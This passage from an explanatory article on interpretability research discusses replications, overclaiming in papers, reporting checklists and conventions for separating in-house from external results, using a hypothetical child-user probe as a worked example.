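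After the outside team filtered the data properly, the main findings still held on both models, but one detail did not. Ortu and colleagues had said that the models store the true fact mainly at the subject, here "iPhone". On Pythia, neither the new results nor the original ones supported this. A reader could have noticed the mismatch in the original paper, but people who have to reproduce the figure are the most likely to check.

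The findings were much less stable when Dotsinski and colleagues changed the conditions:

- *Model.* In Llama 3.1 8B, attention heads were far less specialised. One head contributed heavily to the copied answer, but the contributions to the true answer were spread over many heads.
- *Prompt.* When the second sentence became a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", the score for the false answer dropped markedly. The original effect seems to depend partly on the model completing a sentence it has just seen.
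- *Subject.* More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics. In some categories, the subject's name also contained the right answer, which made recall easier.

The last problem also affected the original study's causal test. Ortu and colleagues had multiplied a few heads' attention to the false answer by five to change which answer the model ranked higher. Dotsinski and colleagues found that this did not work for subjects that were rare in the original data. The exact limits remain uncertain because the subject analysis covered only GPT-2 and a check on a second dataset had just 228 usable prompts.

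The original claim therefore holds for the prompts and models it was based on, but not as a general account of what determines whether language models use memory or context. No one could draw such a precise conclusion about the J-lens, because Nanda had to change the model and the data at once.

### A claim about neurons that awaits a test

In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that the things a neuron responds to are usually related, which challenges the usual reason for studying directions instead of neurons. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a "pole". He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

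The estimate depends on how an auditor decides what counts as one job. Cammarata looks for one idea that covers everything a neuron responds to. For instance, an image-model neuron that seemed to detect both cats and cars now looks to him like a detector of V shapes. He also counts offshoots as part of the same job, such as when a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

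This may well be how networks learn, but it also gives an auditor a lot of freedom in interpretation. With enough effort, people can find a common idea in almost any list, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did with random directions in BERT. A convincing audit would mix real neurons with random directions, hide which is which, and test whether the descriptions predict activity on new text.

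Some of Cammarata's examples give stronger evidence than a plausible label alone. One neuron responded to "pr", strings of encoded text and some Bengali, a seemingly arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found that they also involved "pr" words. This was a test that the label could have failed. But a few such cases cannot support a figure of 90%.

The difference between the 90% and a figure of 1.7% from 2023 does not measure progress, though some readers compared the two. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and 1.7% of the neurons had explanations that predicted their activity well enough to pass a fixed score. The two figures come from different models and measure different things. A neuron could have one main function and still have an explanation that predicts its activity badly.

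Cammarata calls the audits preliminary. He hopes that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls this highly speculative. Even a correct label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. He leaves further details, including results on much larger models, to a companion paper. Outsiders can test the general claim because Qwen3-32B is an open model, but to repeat the 90% audit they will need to know how the neurons were sampled and judged.

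### Replication by machine

AI agents have begun to do some replication work. Nanda reports that a coding agent given Anthropic's paper reproduced the J-lens fairly well, though he recommends checking the result by hand. The GPT-2 replication also relied on AI-written code, which passed its checks. The study's main weakness was a human choice about what to measure.

Agents can also check other people's studies. *The Story is Not the Science* presents MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that reruns a study's code instead of judging only the write-up. Rerunning the code can't show whether a finding holds on another model or with another kind of prompt, and such changes caused problems for the findings of "Competition of Mechanisms". It also requires the code, data and weights, so no outside agent can check Anthropic's experiments on Claude this way.

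## How to report in-house and external results

Rerunning an experiment checks what a team did, but the team can still claim more than the experiment supports, and most readers will remember only the claim. Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens in interpretability research. They compared the wording of 186 claims, from 50 papers written between 2021 and 2026, with the kind of test behind each one.

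### Wording that goes further than the test

The comparison uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claim. The earlier refusal example covers the first two, *association* (a probe predicts refusal) and *intervention* (changing the activations changes how often the model refuses). The third is *counterfactual*, such as the claim that a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it had answered harmfully.

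Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues' third level also includes claims of necessity and uniqueness, such as the claim that no other circuit could do a task.

Each claim received one grade for its method and another for its wording. "Predicts" counted as association and "mediates" as intervention, while "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" counted as counterfactual. The wording was graded higher than the method in 99 of the 185 claims with both grades (53.5%). In 76 of these the difference was one level, typically because a team had patched activations and then written about "the circuit". In the other 23 it was two levels, as when a team trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" something. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so limited space in abstracts does not explain the mismatch.

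Claude Opus 4.5 did the main grading under human oversight. Seven language models then graded all the claims again from the same written instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models, and all seven agreed on whether there was a gap for only 48% of claims. Opus 4.5 was one of the seven, and with a fixed prompt it found gaps in 41.9% of claims, almost 12 percentage points lower than in the main grading. The average across the seven is 51%, which fits the headline result of "roughly half", but the models were trained on much of the same text and could share a bias.

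The result also depends on how literally one reads conventional phrases. A researcher who writes "the circuit" may mean only the circuit the team found. In 12 of the 99 claims, the gap came entirely from phrases like this, and counting those claims as having no gap lowers the rate to 87 out of 185, or 47.0%. The grading instructions also put "encodes" at the third level, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Regrading the claims by the checklist would presumably lower the rate further.

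The study is therefore good evidence that readers can easily take interpretability claims to mean more than the tests support. It does not show that half the findings are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it that way. One of the papers with inflated wording reported a result that several groups had replicated. Joshi and colleagues praise Kramár and colleagues (2026) for the wording "probes fail to generalise", because it describes how a tool performed and makes no claim about the model's internal workings.

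### Checklists in use and proposed standards

Machine-learning conferences already have reporting rules, though these were not written for interpretability. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a checklist in 2021, and its 2026 handbook makes it compulsory. Authors answer 16 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and the answers appear with the published paper. One question is whether the claims reflect how far the results can be expected to generalise. Another covers what kind of variation the error bars capture. A "no" is acceptable if the authors justify it, for instance because error bars would have taken too much compute. None of the questions is about who ran a test or whose data it used, so a team with only in-house results could answer "yes" throughout.

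ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language technology conferences, has a checklist based largely on the NeurIPS one. For the EMNLP 2025 conference, it began publishing the answers as an appendix to each accepted paper. Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for scientists who use machine learning in other fields, for example to predict premature births. Nineteen researchers agreed on its 32 items. One of its eight sections covers *leakage*, which includes any way that information about the test data gets into training, such as rescaling the training and test data together. Another section covers how far the findings apply, on the grounds that researchers are best placed to know the limits of their own study. The EQUATOR Network lists *REFORMS* in its library of reporting guidelines for health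 research, but this does not oblige anyone to use it.

Three proposals deal with interpretability directly. One is a seven-item checklist by Joshi and colleagues, in which researchers state what they measured, the causal level of their method, the level of their claim, whether the method's level is at least as high as the claim's, which alternative explanations remain, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying.

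Lee and colleagues demand more evidence. They want claims to be reproducible, predictive and falsifiable, so that a targeted test could prove them wrong. To make a claim about a feature falsifiable, researchers would specify in advance what an intervention should do and what would count as failure. A predictive claim would let them anticipate problems on untested inputs. Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. Attention maps fail all three, and SAEs fail on reproducibility.

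The passing grade for probes on reproducibility seems generous. Lee and colleagues say a reproducible interpretation should also hold on unfamiliar inputs, but the probes trained on instructed lies did much worse on new kinds of lie. A whole family of methods is probably too broad to grade this way, because one probe may generalize where another does not.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a scale of five tiers called TRUST:

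1. The model predicts well, and the interpretation reflects its internal logic and is useful to the intended users.
2. Independent experts check the interpretation, preferably without knowing which outputs are real findings and which are controls.
3. The interpretation stays the same under small changes to the data, and different users understand it in the same way.
4. The method works on dozens of varied tasks and on cases with known answers.
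5. The interpretation leads to a new experiment in the real world, and the experiment confirms it.

They grade four methods and give the highest grades to iterative random forests, a statistical method for finding interactions between variables such as genes. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that the method had suggested. Interpretability research on language models rarely has such strong evidence. But Yu helped develop all four methods, and the development of iterative random forests inspired the tiers, so the grades are in-house results. Outsiders have not yet shown that they would assign the same grades.

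| Standard | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Answers to 16 questions, with "no" allowed | Compulsory at NeurIPS |
| ACL Rolling Review checklist | Similar answers, made public at EMNLP 2025 | In use |
| *REFORMS* | 32 items on design, data, leakage and limits | Published guideline |
| Joshi and colleagues | Wording no stronger than the method | Proposal |
| Lee and colleagues | Claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive | Proposal |
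| Sanchez and Yu | Evidence graded in five tiers | Proposal |

A careful paper about a single in-house experiment could meet the standards of NeurIPS and of Joshi and colleagues, since a narrow claim needs only narrow evidence. It could not reach the fourth tier of TRUST, and very few current papers on language models could. None of the three proposals calls for authors to mark which scores they produced and which came from outsiders.

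### Nine reporting conventions

If a paper follows these nine conventions, readers can tell its in-house results from its external ones. Some conventions extend questions in the existing checklists, and others guard against failures seen in interpretability research.

1. Put in-house and external scores in separate columns. An average of the two describes neither, and it hides the drop between them, which is the best available estimate of how much the result owes to the team's own data.

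2. For every score, name who ran the test and who supplied the model, the data and the metric, since many results are only partly external. Shared membership belongs here too, as with the entrants in the BlackboxNLP competition who had helped to build its benchmark.

3. State how many settings the team tried and how it chose the one it reports. The best of many scores is partly luck. NeurIPS wants authors to disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments did, for example on failed runs, but a total in processor hours doesn't tell readers how many probes competed for the headline. "We compared 32 layers on validation data and scored one of them on the test data" does.

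4. Give the number of random seeds and an interval for each score, and explain what varied. An interval from resampling the test items shows how much the score depends on those items. It does not show what would happen if the team trained its sparse autoencoder again. When two methods score almost the same, the minimum reliable difference tells readers whether to take the gap seriously.

5. Report baselines on the same data, in the same columns. An external AUROC of 0.74 is impressive if counting words scores 0.55 and disappointing if it scores 0.73. Claims about what a network has learned also need a comparison with a random network.

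6. List the transfers that failed next to those that worked. Three successes out of three attempts are much better evidence than three out of ten, and only the team knows how many attempts there were. Few failures will be published on their own. NeurIPS has a category for negative results, but such a paper must be surprising and must analyse the failure in depth, so a probe that merely doesn't work on a fourth model would rarely qualify. Outside replications have a better outlet in a 2026 NeurIPS track for work on whether published claims reproduce and generalise, which takes papers already accepted by the journal TMLR.

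7. State the scope of the claim, including the models, the language and the kind of text. Trott points out that a finding about one model is a sample from a larger population, which interpretability papers rarely define, and that nobody yet knows what a representative sample of language models would be. He draws a parallel with cognitive science, where English speakers from Western industrialised countries have long been over-represented. GPT-2 and Pythia may play a similar part in interpretability. "In GPT-2 small, on English sentences" is a safer phrase than "in language models", and if the claim covers several models, it should also specify in what sense they share the finding.

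8. Release the code and the weights of everything the team trained, including probes and sparse autoencoders. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, mocks the NeurIPS rules for requiring authors to explain the assumptions behind their error bars while leaving the release of code optional. He has a point, because code exposes errors that error bars can't. Outsiders needed it to discover that a well-known lie detector had set its threshold differently from the description in the paper. A company that cannot release a model's weights can still say whether it would run outsiders' prompts.

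9. Register predictions before the external test, in a dated record that the team cannot edit afterwards. Otherwise, almost any score above chance can pass as success. Joshi and colleagues set a good example. Before they saw their data, they chose 0.6 as the level of agreement between graders that they would call substantial, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement on the wording of claims came out at 0.56, and they reported that it had missed the threshold.

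### One result written in two ways

Suppose a team builds a probe that reads from a chatbot's activations whether the user is a child. The team wrote 1,000 test conversations, half of them with an imaginary child, and the probe has an AUROC of 0.97 on these. On 400 real conversations that another university collected, half of them with children, it has an AUROC of 0.74. The team could write:

> Our probe detects child users with an AUROC of 0.97 and generalises to real conversations collected by an independent university.

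The sentence is defensible, because 0.74 is better than guessing, but most readers will assume that the second score was close to the first. The difference matters a great deal in practice. If the probe's scores for children and adults follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.97 means that it can catch about 63% of the children while wrongly flagging 1% of the adults. With an AUROC of 0.74, it catches about 8% of the children at the same false-positive rate.

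A proper report has a table with 95% intervals and three sentences:

| Detector | In-house AUROC (1,000 invented conversations) | External AUROC (400 real conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on layer 18 | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) | 0.74 (0.69 to 0.79) |
| Word counts | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) | 0.71 (0.66 to 0.76) |

> We chose layer 18 out of 32 on separate validation data. Retraining the probe on five random samples of the training data changed neither score by more than 0.01. The other university ran the external test on our model, using the code and probe we have released. We had registered a prediction of at least 0.85. The same method scored only 0.55 on a second model. We conclude that the user's age group is partly decodable from this model's activations in English conversations like these, but we have not tested whether the model uses it.

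The baseline affects the conclusion almost as much as the external score does. On the real conversations, the probe scores 0.03 higher than the word-count baseline, but their intervals overlap so much that the table alone isn't enough to tell whether reading the activations helped. The team could find out by comparing the two detectors on each conversation, which removes the noise they share.

The proper version is less exciting, and a team might fear that reviewers will mark it down. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. They may not always follow that instruction, but a reviewer who discovers an undisclosed result of 0.74 will be harsher than one who reads it in a table.

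### Cost and early work

Most of these conventions take little effort to follow. The team already knows how many layers it tried and which transfers failed, and can write this down in a few sentences. Checking the wording with language models is also cheap. Joshi and colleagues estimate that grading their claims with eight models cost $139 in total. The most expensive model cost $88 for 186 claims, or about 47 cents each. Because the models often disagreed, a team should treat such a check only as a reason to reread its own sentences.

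Extra training runs and outside tests cost money, and the burden is heaviest for small groups. A fixed requirement of, say, ten retrained sparse autoencoders would keep some of these groups out of the field without making large laboratories more careful. The NeurIPS approach is better because it lets authors omit an expensive test if they say so and explain why. Readers then know to treat the result as untested in that respect.

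Recht's broader complaint is that the big ideas in machine learning have come from hunches and not from careful procedure. This may be true, but it concerns how to find ideas, and a team that follows a hunch can still report honestly how the external test went.

Early work deserves publication for the same reason. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist should not discourage exploratory research, and that a narrow claim with clear limits contributes more than a broad one that goes beyond its evidence. NeurIPS accepts "Concept & Feasibility" papers, whose very original ideas may be too large for one paper to validate, but it still expects strong support for their claims and directs partly supported ideas to workshops. Researchers can present an in-house result on one model at a workshop or on a blog if they call it preliminary.

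However, a label such as "preliminary" or "in-house" has to appear with the number itself. Nick Cammarata called his neuron audits preliminary, and some readers still compared his figure of 90% with one from a different kind of study. A caveat in the last paragraph is easily lost when somebody quotes the abstract. "About 90% in a preliminary in-house audit of one model" is clumsier than "about 90%" but much harder to misquote.

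### When a benchmark stops being external

The most serious objection is that scores on an external benchmark can stop being external as a team reuses the data. Suppose the team with the child-user probe is disappointed by its 0.74, tries 20 revised versions on the same 400 conversations, and reports the best score, 0.81. Outsiders still collected the data, but the team has now used it to make choices, just as it used its own validation set.

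Part of the gain is luck. If none of the revisions helped, and chance made their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.015, we would still expect the best of the 20 to score about 0.77. The rest could be a real improvement, or the revised probe may have picked up some quirk of these conversations, such as a topic that came up more often with children. Testing on fresh conversations can separate these explanations, but a narrower interval or more seeds can't.

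Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge interpretability methods by how well they do on practical proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would also do well on the proxy but fail on the real problem. Tuning makes such explanations more likely, because it favours whatever raises the score. Sparse autoencoders, for example, can score well on reconstruction and sparsity without finding the model's own concepts.

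A team can guard against this by fixing its method before it looks at the benchmark and by reporting how many times it has scored any version on it. In the example, the team could honestly report "0.74 on first use, 0.81 after 20 revisions on the same data" and put only the 0.74 in the external column. Private test sets help by hiding the answers, but a team that can submit repeatedly and see each score can still slowly tune its method to them. A benchmark's maintainers can limit submissions or hold back part of the data for a single final test.

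A whole field can also tune to a benchmark without any team misbehaving, because researchers read each other's papers and adopt the recipes that scored well. A newcomer who submits only once may then be using a layer, a prompt format and a training recipe that earlier teams selected on the same test. Counting the newcomer's submissions would not reveal this. The safest external score comes from a benchmark whose data nobody had seen when the method was fixed.
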